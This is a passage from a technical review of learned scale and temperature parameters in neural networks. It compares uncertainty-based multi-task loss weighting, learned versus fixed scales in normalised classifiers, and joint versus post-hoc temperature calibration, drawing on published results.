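| Learned σ | learned | 63.4% | 3.50 | 0.522 |

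Overlap is the area that the predicted and true regions share, divided by the area they cover together. Learned weights did much better than equal weights but only slightly better than searched weights, with 0.6 points more overlap, 3% less instance error and 5% less depth error. The search was coarse, and the table gives no spread across repeated runs, so the small advantage over searched weights could be partly chance. Learning all three tasks was also not always best, since the instance error was lower, at 3.42, with only the two segmentation tasks.

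These are good results for a method that needs no search, but they measure accuracy, not calibration. The learned values are a problem for the noise interpretation. In the final model, trained at full resolution, σ² for semantic segmentation was 0.60 after 500 iterations and 0.075 at the end of training. The dataset had not changed, so its noise can't have fallen eightfold. Kendall and colleagues attribute the drop to the model, which "becomes more effective at a task", so its error and uncertainty decrease. They also note that σ depends on the unit of measurement. Expressing depth in centimetres instead of metres would multiply its σ² by 10,000 under the Gaussian model.

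### Computing σ instead of learning it

If the best σ is a simple function of the loss, it can be calculated instead of learned. Kirchdorfer, Elich and colleagues (2024), in *Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning*, derive σ = √(2L) for cross-entropy and corresponding formulas for regression losses. They then drop the constants and weight each task by 1/L, recalculated for every batch. They treat this weight as a constant when computing gradients, because otherwise the weighted loss would be L/L = 1 and the network would learn nothing.

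Weighting each loss L by 1/L amounts to minimising its logarithm, so the units of the loss no longer matter. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) proves that any rescaling of a loss cancels out and confirms this in a toy experiment with two depth tasks.

Kirchdorfer and colleagues mainly criticise the learned σ for adapting slowly. They trained a network on NYUv2, a set of indoor photographs with three tasks, starting the task weights once at the usual equal values and once at the final values from an earlier run. The two sets of weights took about 100 of the 400 epochs to converge. This is plausible for their optimiser, Adam, which typically moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate at each step. With their learning rate of 0.00005 for this network and 318 steps per epoch, a parameter would typically move by at most about 1.6 in 100 epochs. Kendall and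 colleagues had seen σ settle within 100 iterations from very different starting values, but they used another optimiser and a higher learning rate.

In an extreme test, Kirchdorfer and colleagues multiplied the segmentation loss by 10,000 and the depth loss by 0.1. The network with learned σ went from roughly matching separate networks to being 42% worse on average. With computed weights, it was 2.5% better than separate networks. They ran this test with a single random seed.

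Their main benchmark used ordinary losses and tuned the learning rate and weight decay for every method. It added CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits with 40 yes-or-no attributes, each treated as a task. The figures below are average percentage changes in the test metrics relative to separate single-task networks, so lower is better.

| Data and network | Equal weights | Learned σ | Computed 1/L | Computed, with softmax | Best fixed weights |
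|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYUv2, SegNet | 4.6 | −0.3 | 0.0 | −2.3 | −5.3 |
| NYUv2, ResNet-50 | −7.1 | −7.2 | −9.1 | −9.8 | −9.7 |
| NYUv2, ResNet-101 | −10.1 | −10.4 | −11.9 | −12.3 | −12.5 |
| CityScapes, SegNet | 59.9 | 9.0 | 5.5 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| CityScapes, ResNet-50 | 5.3 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| CityScapes, ResNet-101 | 7.0 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | −2.4 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −4.0 | not feasible |

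The column "with softmax" shows results for the method they recommend. It passes the values of 1/L through a softmax, which makes the task weights sum to 1. This softmax has its own temperature, which they tune on validation data. The temperature controls how evenly the tasks share the weight and is unrelated to the class probabilities.

Computing σ exactly did better than learning it in four of the seven settings and worse in three, so slow updating is probably not the main weakness of the learned σ when the losses have similar sizes. The softmax version beat the learned σ in all seven settings, but it has an extra hyperparameter to tune. The learned σ beat equal weights in six settings, sometimes only slightly.

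CelebA is the exception because σ² = 2L. The network could drive the training loss of most attributes almost to zero, which made their σ² tiny and their weights large, and this pushed the training loss down further. Validation performance peaked after six epochs on average, compared with 61 for the softmax version. For the attribute "bald", the training loss kept falling while the test loss rose. Under the noise interpretation, the labels for baldness were becoming less noisy even though the network's predictions on new faces were getting worse.

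A more recent application has only classification tasks. In *Uncertainty-Weighted Multi-Task CNN for Joint DoA and Rain-Rate Estimation*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a network on simulated radar signals to find the direction of two sources and classify rainfall into six levels. Learned weights gave lower direction errors than either of two fixed weightings at every noise level. For rainfall, they gave much higher accuracy than equal weights on the noisiest signals (94.2% against 87.1%) but slightly lower accuracy at the other four noise levels.

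### Does the learned value track noise?

The noise interpretation is still standard. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) describes σ as reflecting the "intrinsic noise level" of a task. *Parameter-Efficient Subspace Decoupling ViT for Mitigating Multi-Task Negative Transfer in Histological Scoring* (2026) uses the method to score liver tissue for three signs of disease, partly because the labels for these signs differ in noise. Its formula has an extra factor of ½ in front of the loss, which makes the best σ² equal to L instead of 2L, so the numerical value depends partly on convention.

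Nobody appears to have published a test in 2025 or 2026 that adds a known share of wrong labels to a classification task and checks whether the learned σ² follows it. The closest tests use regression. In their 2024 paper, Kirchdorfer and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data with Gaussian noise of known size. When the function was simple, the learned σ approached the true noise. When it was too complex for the network, the results were as follows:

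| True noise (standard deviation) | Learned σ, 100 data points | Learned σ, most data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.817 | 0.173 |
| 0.1 | 0.814 | 0.196 |
| 0.2 | 0.816 | 0.222 |
| 0.3 | 0.817 | 0.331 |

With 100 data points, σ contained no information about the noise. With the largest dataset, σ rose with the noise but was always too high, because it also included the error of a network that could not represent the function. Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison across networks and datasets of different sizes, and found that σ approaches the true noise as the network and dataset grow.

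This is the best evidence for the noise interpretation, but the 2024 experiment drew fresh noise at every training step, so the network could never memorise it. Real labels stay the same across epochs, so a large network can memorise their noise, and σ can end up too low.

Hikal, Becker and Gipp (2026), in *LogSigma at SemEval-2026 Task 3*, go furthest in interpreting the learned values. Their system reads a text and predicts its valence (how positive it is) and arousal (how intense it is) on scales from 1 to 9. They trained it separately for each language, and they call the learned σ² a "zero-cost diagnostic" of how hard each prediction is. English and Nigerian Pidgin had almost identical values, which they attribute to the two languages being related. Japanese and Russian also matched each other, which they attribute to similar pretraining.

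The table gives their values for one random seed, next to the squared valence error of the final system on development data.

| Language | σ², valence | σ², arousal | Squared valence error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese (finance) | 0.392 | 0.469 | 0.64 |
| Russian (restaurants) | 0.394 | 0.472 | 0.81 |
| Tatar (restaurants) | 0.394 | 0.472 | 2.06 |
| Chinese (environment) | 0.394 | 0.471 | 0.22 |
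| English (environment) | 0.912 | 0.418 | 1.61 |
| Nigerian Pidgin (politics) | 0.911 | 0.418 | 0.32 |

The error for Tatar is nine times that for Chinese, but their σ² values match to three decimals. With another seed, the Chinese value for valence is 0.888. The program starts each σ² at a random number between 0.2 and 1.0, and all 48 values Hikal and colleagues list lie in that range. The most likely explanation is that σ² barely moved from its starting value, even though its learning rate was 2,500 times that of the language model. Runs that use the same seed and draw random numbers in the same order start from the same values, so unrelated languages can have matching σ² values.

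The system still ranked first on five of the seven datasets they entered, so a system can evidently do well with σ² values that measure nothing. In their comparison, learned weighting lowered the error by 0.5% to 11.2%, but the weighted systems also averaged three runs, which they estimate lowers it by 3% to 5%.

When a network learns a noise parameter for each input, that parameter can track bad labels. *Learning Disease State from Noisy Ordinal Disease Progression Labels* (2025) reports this for pairs of eye scans. A single σ² per task cannot track bad labels, but it is a reasonable way to weight losses automatically, particularly when their sizes differ greatly. A careful search for fixed weights sometimes does better. A single σ² is little help in judging how far to trust a prediction, because at best it gives the same information as the average training loss, which the engineer already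 has.

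## How the learned scale moves during training

A normalised classifier is the best setting in which to observe the learned scale β, because β is identifiable there. Even so, its value depends on the number of classes, apart from any effect of uncertainty.

Suppose the features of an image point exactly along the correct class vector, so that this cosine is 1, and are at right angles to all the other class vectors, so that those cosines are 0. With C classes, the probability of the correct class is

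p = exp(β) / (exp(β) + C − 1)

A confidence of 99% then requires β = ln(99(C − 1)), which is about 6.8 with 10 classes and 11.5 with 1,000. If β stays at 6.8, confidence falls from 99% with 10 classes to 90% with 100 and 47% with 1,000.

Assuming right angles to the wrong classes is realistic. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) trained a face-recognition network in *AdaCos*, the average angle to those classes stayed near 90° throughout. They concluded that a formula could set the scale. Their simplest version, β = √2 · ln(C − 1), depends only on the number of classes, C, and gives the correct class a probability of one half when its angle is 45°. For 1,000 classes, β is 9.8.

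### A logarithmic climb

Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2018), in *Fix Your Classifier*, asked whether a network needs to train its last layer. They normalised the features and replaced the class vectors with fixed random ones, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The last layer then had only the scale β and one constant per class to train. β grew with the logarithm of training time, which they linked to the theorem of Soudry and colleagues on separable data.

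That theorem assumes no weight decay, but Hoffer and colleagues applied the same weight decay to β as to an ordinary last layer. Weight decay eventually stops this kind of growth, so their curve presumably shows the part of training before that happens.

Fixing the last layer hardly reduced the accuracy of image networks. ResNet-50, a widely used one, reached 75.3% on ImageNet whether the layer was fixed or learned, and for four other networks the difference was within half a percentage point. However, training error on CIFAR-10 was considerably higher with the fixed layer. Hoffer and colleagues suggest this is because an ordinary network can fit a difficult training image by lengthening its features, which normalisation prevents. A small language model did worse with fixed word vectors, reaching a validation perplexity (the exponential of the NLL) of 81.2, against 74.1 when it learned them.

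They also tried fixing β on CIFAR-10, and values of 1 and 10 both gave about the same validation accuracy as learning it. But with ten class vectors at right angles and β = 1, the highest possible confidence is about 24%, ignoring the class constants. Such a network is right more than 90% of the time but never more than 24% confident, so equal accuracy is no evidence that a scale is well calibrated.

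### A scale of 120 on ImageNet

In *Temperature in Cosine-based Softmax Loss* (Kobayashi, 2025), a ResNet-50 with a trainable scale finished training on ImageNet at β = 120.8, with an accuracy of 75.51%. Accuracy was 77.76% with a fixed scale of 20 and 77.12% with an ordinary softmax without normalisation.

His explanation, like that of Joy and colleagues, is that β keeps rising once the network classifies most training images correctly. Ranjan, Castillo and Chellappa had similarly found a high learned scale in *L2-constrained Softmax Loss for Discriminative Face Verification* (2017), which they attribute to the network fitting easy faces. At a false-accept rate of one in 10,000, their network accepted 69.8% of genuine matches with a learned scale and 74.4% with the best fixed one. When they trained on 58,207 people instead of 13,403, both accepted 83.2%. They normalised only the features,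 so the class vectors could still grow and the learned scale is not fully identifiable. *CosFace* (2018) also recommends fixing the scale.

The explanation gets the direction right but can't by itself account for a value as high as 120. If the features sat on their class vectors, the slope that drives β would shrink in proportion to exp(−β), and no feasible training run would take β much beyond 20. The features must have moved too, and Kobayashi's experiments with fixed scales on ImageNet show how. The fourth column below multiplies β by the cosine of the average angle to estimate roughly the correct class's scaled logit. The last column gives the accuracy on 200 bird species when only a new last layer is trained on top of the finished network.

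| Fixed β | ImageNet accuracy | Average angle to the correct class vector | β × cosine | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77.09% | 31° | 8.6 | 47.1% |
| 20 | 77.76% | 53° | 12.1 | 62.9% |
| 30 | 77.66% | 63° | 13.6 | 70.3% |
| 40 | 77.52% | 69° | 14.5 | 73.8% |
| 60 | 76.88% | 74° | 16.2 | 75.6% |

Tripling β from 20 to 60 raises the scaled logit by only a third, because the features end up further from their class vectors. The network can therefore offset much of a change in β even when it cannot rescale anything. A β of 120.8 does not make the probabilities six times as sharp as a β of 20. Kobayashi did not measure calibration, so we don't know whether that network was overconfident.

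These angles also count against a probabilistic interpretation of β. *Crystal Loss and Quality Pooling for Unconstrained Face Verification and Recognition* (2018) identifies the scale with the concentration of a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is the equivalent of a Gaussian for directions. At higher concentrations, a class's features cluster more tightly around their mean direction. If β measured this concentration, networks with a larger β would have tighter classes, but in Kobayashi's networks the classes are looser. When he set β by maximum likelihood under a model of this kind, he got 0.14, and accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. He blames this partly on the difficulty of fitting such a distribution to 2,048-dimensional features.

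### A scale set by geometry

Kobayashi's method calculates β instead of learning it. For each training image, it averages the class vectors with the softmax probabilities as weights, and picks the β that brings this average closest to the image's feature vector. The calculation does not use the label. On ImageNet, β averaged 12.83, with an accuracy of 77.27%. The calculated β fell during training as the features approached the class vectors, while the trainable scale rose.

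The table compares his averages with the β that the class-count formula requires for 99% confidence. "LT" marks datasets in which a few classes have most of the images.

| Dataset | Classes | β for 99% confidence | Geometric β | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 9.2 | 11.2 | 78.3% |
| Food-101 | 101 | 9.2 | 8.3 | 83.3% |
| Places-LT | 365 | 10.5 | 11.8 | 28.0% |
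| ImageNet | 1,000 | 11.5 | 12.8 | 77.3% |
| ImageNet-LT | 1,000 | 11.5 | 12.8 | 49.2% |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 8,142 | 13.6 | 18.5 | 67.8% |

The geometric β broadly follows the number of classes rather than accuracy. The network trained on ImageNet-LT makes more than twice as many mistakes as the one trained on ImageNet, but their scales differ by less than 0.1. A scale can evidently suit a network well without indicating how often the network is wrong.

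### The scale as a learning-rate control

β also changes what the network learns. Agarwala and colleagues analysed this for ordinary classifiers with a fixed β. Before scaling, the gradient of the loss with respect to the correct class's logit is β(p − 1), and for any other class k it is βpₖ. So β multiplies every gradient that reaches the weights. It then multiplies the resulting change in the logits a second time, on their way into the softmax. With a learning rate of η, the scaled logits therefore move at a rate proportional to ηβ². This is why networks with the same ηβ² start out along the same path.

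Networks with large and small β train differently because β, which multiplies the logits, affects how far the weights have to move. To raise a scaled logit by 1, the network must raise the unscaled one by 1/β, which is 0.1 for β = 10 and 100 for β = 0.01. When its weights move only a little, a network behaves like a linear model whose features stay nearly fixed. A network with a large β can learn a great deal through such small movements, but one with a small β has to change its features before it has learned much. This often improves accuracy but makes training slower and less stable.

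Agarwala and colleagues found that the best learning rate was roughly proportional to 1/β. On ImageNet, setting β to 0.3 raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 76.51% to 77.37%, slightly more than label smoothing did (77.17%). In their networks without batch normalisation, the logits mostly ended up at a similar size for every β, so the differences in accuracy came from the path training took and had little to do with final confidence.

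When β is trainable, this control changes during training. If β rises from 1 to 10 at a constant learning rate, ηβ² rises a hundredfold. In a normalised classifier, the effect also differs between images. The next table gives the size of the gradient on the correct class's cosine for 1,000 classes, again with all other cosines at 0.

| β | Correct cosine 0.1 | Correct cosine 0.5 | Correct cosine 0.9 |
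|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 19.9 | 0.87 | 0.0003 |
| 60 | 42.7 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

With β = 5, training keeps pulling the features towards the class vector even when they are nearly aligned with it. With β = 60, training pulls hard on images the network has not yet learned and stops as soon as the angle between the features and the class vector is somewhat below 90°. A rising β therefore works as a higher learning rate for some images and as an early stop for others. This also explains the wide angles in Kobayashi's networks with large β.

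The effect on the features is large. In the bird experiment above, accuracy rose from 47.1% to 75.6% as β went from 10 to 60, although accuracy on ImageNet barely changed. *Unpacking Softmax* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2025) reports the same tendency in ordinary classifiers. At a high temperature the probabilities start out nearly equal, and the network has to enlarge its logits quickly to separate them. It does so by amplifying a few directions in every layer, which come to dominate. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the number of independent directions in the logits fell from 947 to 128. The final layer also became less useful for unfamiliar data. A simple classifier trained on its features did 22% worse than one trained on the best layer, compared with 5% worse in the baseline network.

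Kobayashi found that training with a small β made it easier to separate correctly classified images from misclassified ones by confidence. With the highest cosine as the confidence score, the average precision, for which 1 is perfect, was 0.940 at β = 10 and 0.913 at β = 60. Rescaling the logits after training cannot remove this difference, because it doesn't change the order of the scores.

In *Analytical Softmax Temperature Setting from Feature Dimensions for Model- and Domain-Robust Classification*, Hasegawa and Sakai (2025) looked for the fixed training temperature that gives the best accuracy in ordinary classifiers with batch normalisation just before the last layer. A logit is a sum with one term per feature, so its spread grows with the square root of the number of features, M. Their fitted rule is T = 0.7239√M − 4.706, which gives about 12 for 512 features and 28 for 2,048. A refined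 version lowers T when there are more classes and raises it when the classes are harder to separate, though only the adjustment for separability relates to uncertainty.

### What moves the value

The earlier formula for the best-fitting β lets us compare the main influences on it. If the training error is ε, and the cosine is c with the preferred class and 0 with all the others, then β = ln((C − 1)(1 − ε)/ε) / c. In the rows with no training errors, β depends instead on the weight-decay penalty λβ²/2 or on training time, measured as steps times learning rate from a start at β = 1.

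| Situation | β |
|---|---|
| 1,000 classes, 1% training error, cosine 1 | 11.5 |
| The same with 10 classes | 6.8 |
| The same with 1,000 classes and 10% training error | 9.1 |
| The same with 1% training error and cosine 0.5 | 23.0 |
| 1,000 classes, no mistakes, λ = 0.0001 | 13.5 |
| The same with λ = 0.001 | 11.4 |
| 1,000 classes, no mistakes, no weight decay, training time 100 | 11.4 |
| The same with training time 1,000 | 13.8 |

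Label noise lowers β by raising the training error, provided the network does not memorise the wrong labels. Increasing the share of wrong labels from 1% to 10% then lowers β by 2.4, about as much as making weight decay ten times stronger or training for a tenth as long. Going from 1,000 classes to 10 lowers β by 4.7, and halving the cosine doubles it. Estimating label noise from β therefore requires knowing the weight decay, training length, number of classes and cosine.

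A fairer comparison would keep the network, classes, optimiser and schedule the same and vary the share of wrong labels. None of the studies that logged β did this.

The learning rate of β matters as well. Scott, Gallagher and Mozer (2021), in *von Mises–Fisher Loss*, warn that if β learns too quickly, training can lower the loss by driving β up within the first few epochs, before the network has learned good features. They train the logarithm of β, start it at β = 1 for networks trained from scratch, and give it a smaller learning rate than the other weights. For the normalised classifier on CIFAR-100, the best rate in their search was 5,000 times smaller. With one exception, a β learned this way did at least as well as the fixed values they tried. Kobayashi's learned scale, however, did worse than a fixed one, so the handling of β may matter more than whether it is trainable. *Revisiting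 lp-constrained Softmax Loss* (2022) found no difference in final accuracy between a learned scale and a scale of 1 on seven of eight datasets. The learned scale was better on the eighth, which the paper relates to the number of classes.

### Calibration with a learned scale

Of these studies, only Scott and colleagues' measured calibration. They trained each type of classifier five times on each of four image datasets, after a separate search for its best settings. Their "cosine" classifier is a normalised classifier with a learned β. ArcFace, a variant from face recognition, adds a fixed angle to the correct class during training to make the task harder. The von Mises–Fisher classifier treats each feature vector as a random direction whose spread depends on the vector's length before normalisation. The table gives the ECE in per cent before and after post-hoc temperature scaling. Fashion-MNIST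 consists of small pictures of clothing.

| Classifier | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 12.4 → 5.5 | 8.8 → 2.7 | 20.6 → 2.2 |
| Cosine, learned β | 7.9 → 4.2 | 8.9 → 6.4 | 21.8 → 10.8 |
| ArcFace, learned β | 11.0 → 7.2 | 10.0 → 8.7 | 26.4 → 15.7 |
| Von Mises–Fisher, learned β | 4.2 → 5.0 | 5.9 → 5.3 | 7.9 → 8.0 |

Before post-hoc correction, the cosine classifier was better calibrated than the ordinary one on Fashion-MNIST and about as badly calibrated on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Post-hoc correction was therefore still useful after learning β on the training data. An ECE of 21.8% at an accuracy of 70.6% makes it likely that these networks were overconfident, although the table does not prove it.

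It's harder to say how much of the error is due to learning β. Scott and colleagues compared learned with fixed scales only by classification accuracy and retrieval performance. They list the starting value and learning rate of β for every network but not its final value. Hoffer and colleagues and Kobayashi report how β moved but not how well calibrated the result was, and calibration can't be worked out from the logged values of β without the cosines.

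Post-hoc temperature scaling brought the ordinary classifier's ECE on CIFAR-100 down to 2.2%, but the cosine classifier's only to 10.8%. Scott and colleagues suspect that the post-hoc temperature interferes with the learned β. Interference can't fully explain the cosine classifier's result, because dividing the logits by T just replaces β with β/T. For the same cosines, a proper fit on held-out data reaches the same final scale whatever value of β training produced. So either the fit stopped short of the minimum, or no single scale can calibrate these cosines well.

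The second possibility is plausible, because normalisation discards the length of the feature vector, which differs from image to image. Scott and colleagues found that this length helps to tell the cosine classifier's right answers from its wrong ones, even though it doesn't affect the probabilities. On CIFAR-100, a randomly chosen correct answer had a longer vector than a randomly chosen wrong one 84% of the time. The von Mises–Fisher classifier does use the length, and its ECE on CIFAR-100 was 7.9% without any correction on held-out data. An ordinary network with post-hoc scaling still did considerably better.

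## Fitting the temperature on training data or on held-out data

The question of which data to fit a scale on is older than deep learning. It came up in the 1990s with support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes by the widest possible margin. An SVM gives each input a score f, positive for one class and negative for the other, but no probability. Platt (1999), in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, trained the SVM first and then fitted a sigmoid that turns its scores into probabilities:

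p = 1 / (1 + exp(A·f + B))

Platt's sigmoid is a two-class softmax with a scale of −A and a shift B. Platt warned that fitting A and B by minimising the NLL on the examples that trained the SVM gives a biased result. SVM training puts many of these examples exactly on the edge of the margin, where f is 1 or −1. New examples rarely land there, and more of them fall on the wrong side, so the sigmoid would be fitted to scores unlike those the SVM gives new examples.

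Platt proposed two remedies. The simpler one is to hold out some of the data, for example 30%, train the SVM on the rest and fit the sigmoid on the held-out scores. The other is three-fold cross-validation, which trains three SVMs on two thirds of the data each, fits the sigmoid on each SVM's scores for the third it was not trained on, and then trains a final SVM on all the data. This uses the full dataset for both the final SVM and the sigmoid, but takes four training runs instead of one.

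He also softened the targets, replacing 1 with (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) for positive examples and 0 with 1/(N₋ + 2) for negative ones, where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With 50 examples of each, the targets are 0.98 and 0.02. This keeps the scale finite even if the scores separate the classes perfectly, but it does not remove the bias. With 5,000 training examples per class, the positive target is 0.9998, so a sigmoid fitted to perfectly separated training scores would still give probabilities very close to 0 or 1 for every prediction, whatever the error rate on new data.

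### Overfitting the probabilities

Neural networks have the same problem, often more severely, because many can fit their training data almost perfectly. In the 110-layer network of Guo and colleagues, a tenfold cut in the learning rate at epoch 250 sharply lowered both test error and test NLL. Test NLL then rose while test error kept falling. Guo and colleagues conclude that the network "learns better classification accuracy at the expense of well-modeled probabilities".

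The effect was larger in larger networks. On CIFAR-100, a small five-layer network had an ECE of 4.85% before any correction, while the 110-layer network had 16.53%. The networks differ in other ways too, so Guo and colleagues do not claim that size causes miscalibration, but ECE also grew when they increased only the depth or only the width.

Mukhoti and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks Using Focal Loss*, trace the rise in test NLL to the misclassified test images, on which the network becomes increasingly confident. They link this increasing confidence to growth in the network's weights. Their remedy, the focal loss, reduces the contribution of examples that the network already classifies confidently.

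A temperature trained on the same images as the model's weights can't correct overconfidence, because the training loss keeps falling while the test loss rises. Anyone who argues for learning the temperature and weights jointly therefore has to explain what else would limit the model's confidence.

### Training a calibrator with the network

Kalampalikis and colleagues offer one answer, and the most direct comparison so far between joint and post-hoc fitting. A calibrator is any function that adjusts a network's probabilities, such as a temperature. Their method, Calibration in One Go (COG), treats training as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The calibrator is the leader and the network is the follower. In practice each training step updates both:

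θ_cal ← θ_cal − λ_c · (slope of L with respect to θ_cal)

θ_net ← θ_net − λ_f · (slope of L with respect to θ_net)

Here θ_cal stands for the calibrator's parameters, θ_net for the network's other weights, and L for the cross-entropy on a batch of training images. The calibrator's learning rate λ_c must be smaller than the network's, λ_f, so that the network has time to adapt to the calibrator. One pass through the network gives both gradients, so a step takes about as much computation as in ordinary training.

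The method has several versions. COG-TS adds a single trainable temperature, which is jointly learned in the sense used so far. COG-MS adds a matrix and a vector, the joint counterpart of matrix scaling. COG-FC, the version Kalampalikis and colleagues recommend, adds no parameters. It treats the network's own last layer as the calibrator and trains it more slowly than the rest. Its results are good, but they are not evidence for learning a temperature, because COG-FC has no temperature parameter.

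Their argument for joint training is that a network can reach many equally good solutions. Post-hoc calibration takes whichever one training happened to find and adjusts it, while a calibrator that trains alongside the network can influence which one it finds. The difficulty is that leader and follower minimise the same loss on the same images. A leader who anticipates the follower's response has to add a term to its own slope:

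∂L/∂θ_cal + (∂L/∂θ_net) · (change in the follower's best θ_net per change in θ_cal)

At the follower's best response, ∂L/∂θ_net is zero and the extra term disappears. Training therefore has the same stationary points as ordinary joint training, whatever the two learning rates. A slow calibrator can still change the path of training and how far it has got when it stops. But the objective does not favour solutions that are well calibrated on new data, so whether the method works is an empirical question.

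### The results on familiar images

Kalampalikis and colleagues trained a ResNet-101, a 101-layer image network, from scratch on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They trained for 300 epochs with the Adam optimiser, using five random seeds. They held out 20% of the training images for CIFAR-10 and SVHN and 5% for CIFAR-100, and fitted the post-hoc corrections on the held-out images. The table gives average results on the test images.

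| Method | NLL, SVHN | NLL, CIFAR-10 | NLL, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.32 | 0.64 | 2.98 | 90.5% | 65.0% |
| Post-hoc temperature | 0.19 | 0.38 | 1.78 | 90.5% | 65.0% |
| Post-hoc matrix | 0.16 | 0.28 | 19.10 | 90.7% | 46.4% |
| COG-TS (learned temperature) | 0.16 | 0.40 | 1.30 | 89.5% | 67.6% |
| COG-FC (slow last layer) | 0.16 | 0.38 | 1.08 | 89.9% | 70.5% |

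Both COG versions did better than a post-hoc temperature on SVHN and much better on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, COG-FC matched the post-hoc temperature and COG-TS was slightly worse, by about as much as results varied between seeds. Part of the gain on CIFAR-100 comes from higher accuracy, which also lowers NLL, but calibration improved as well. With ten bins, ECE was 26.6% without correction, 18.9% with a post-hoc temperature, 11.1% with COG-TS and 8.0% with COG-FC.

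The learned temperature did less well elsewhere. On a vision transformer (a different type of image network) trained on CIFAR-10, COG-TS had an NLL of 0.81, the same as the uncorrected network, while post-hoc scaling lowered it to 0.76. COG-FC also reached 0.76, and its accuracy was 1.5 points higher than the uncorrected network's. On the 40 yes-or-no attributes of CelebA, COG-TS had a lower average NLL than post-hoc scaling (0.22 against 0.24) but a higher ECE (5.8% against 4.4% with 500 bins).

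### How far the temperature could move

The learning rates suggest that the temperature had little to do with the gain on CIFAR-100. COG-TS trained T there with a learning rate of 0.00001, which with Adam is also roughly the most that T could move in one step. An epoch had 186 steps. The schedule divided the learning rate by ten every ten epochs, so the possible steps add up to

186 × 10 × 0.00001 × (1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + …) ≈ 0.02

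T could change by at most about 0.02 over the whole of training. If the schedule applied only to the network and T kept its full learning rate for all 300 epochs, the limit would be about 0.56. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, where T's learning rate was ten times higher, the limits with the schedule are 0.17 and 0.25. A change of 0.02 in the temperature can't lower an NLL from 2.98 to 1.30 or raise accuracy.

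The learning rate schedule is the more likely cause. The uncorrected networks trained with a learning rate of 0.0001, and Kalampalikis and colleagues describe the tenfold cuts only for the COG runs. In those runs, the rate started at 0.001 and fell to 0.0001 after 10 epochs and 0.000001 after 30. The networks hardly changed after that, so training in effect stopped a tenth of the way through. Early stopping limits the growth of the weights and therefore overconfidence. It could account for most of the drop in NLL without any calibrator.

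The last layer of COG-FC is also limited in how far it can move. On CIFAR-100 it had the same learning rate as the temperature of COG-TS, so each of its weights, like that temperature, could move by only about 0.02. Weights in a layer with 2,048 inputs usually start at random values between −0.022 and 0.022, from which the norm of the layer could grow to at most about 2.6 times its initial size. This directly limits the scale of the logits, although the earlier layers can still increase that scale by lengthening the features.

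COG-TS has no such limit. Its last layer trained at the network's rate, a hundred times faster than T, and a last layer can do anything that a temperature can. When T is slowed down, the last layer can sharpen the probabilities instead. This would explain why COG-FC had the lower NLL on CIFAR-100, and it fits the theory better than the idea that a slow temperature calibrates the network.

Training an ordinary network with COG's learning rate and schedule, and training COG with equal learning rates for calibrator and network, would settle much of this. Kalampalikis and colleagues report neither experiment. Their vision transformer experiment comes closest to such a control, because the network's learning rate was 0.0001, the same value they give for their uncorrected models. In that experiment, the learned temperature did not improve NLL.

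The accuracy gain also depended on the network. With a Wide ResNet, which has fewer layers but more channels in each, COG-FC lowered accuracy from 69.5% to 67.9% on CIFAR-100 and from 91.3% to 88.9% on CIFAR-10. It still had a better NLL on CIFAR-100 than post-hoc scaling, at 1.19 against 1.44. The uncorrected ResNet-101 was probably a weak starting point, since its 65.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100 is well below the 72% that Guo and colleagues reached with 110 layers in 2017.

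### A post-hoc fit that stopped short

The comparison also depends on how well the post-hoc temperature fits, and an ECE of 18.9% after correction is suspiciously high. Guo and colleagues got the ECE below 2.5% for all five of their CIFAR-100 networks. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) measured about 2% or less for two networks on the same dataset.

Berta and colleagues also compared programs for temperature scaling and found that several of them fit T badly. Most search for T with a general-purpose optimiser, whose step size sometimes leaves it short of the best value. Their own program uses the fact that the loss is convex in β, which means its slope only ever increases. It starts with a wide range of values for log β, checks the sign of the slope in the middle, discards the half that cannot contain the minimum, and repeats this 30 times. (The difficulty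 is an old one. Lin, Lin and Weng, in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, had to improve Platt's algorithm for his two parameters to guarantee that it converges.)

Kalampalikis and colleagues used this newer library for every post-hoc method except temperature scaling, for which they used the original program from 2017. Their CIFAR-10 results suggest that this mattered. Matrix scaling, fitted with the newer library, gave an NLL of 0.28, while temperature scaling of the same networks gave 0.38. This gap is unusual, since Guo and colleagues found the two methods about equally good on CIFAR-10. When Guo and colleagues gave each class its own multiplier, the fitted multipliers were nearly identical, so a single temperature would have been enough. Kalampalikis and colleagues also found that post-hoc temperature scaling raised the average NLL on CelebA from 0.23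 to 0.24, although the method picks T to minimise exactly this loss on held-out data.

This evidence doesn't prove that the fit stopped early, because the networks may have been unusual in some other way. But if the fit did stop early, a proper one would make COG-FC lose on CIFAR-10, where it now ties, and would shrink its lead on CIFAR-100. Matrix scaling already beats every version of COG on CIFAR-10. It fails on CIFAR-100, where it has to fit 10,100 parameters with only 2,500 held-out images, but a single temperature avoids that problem because it is only one parameter.

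### Held-out data by another route

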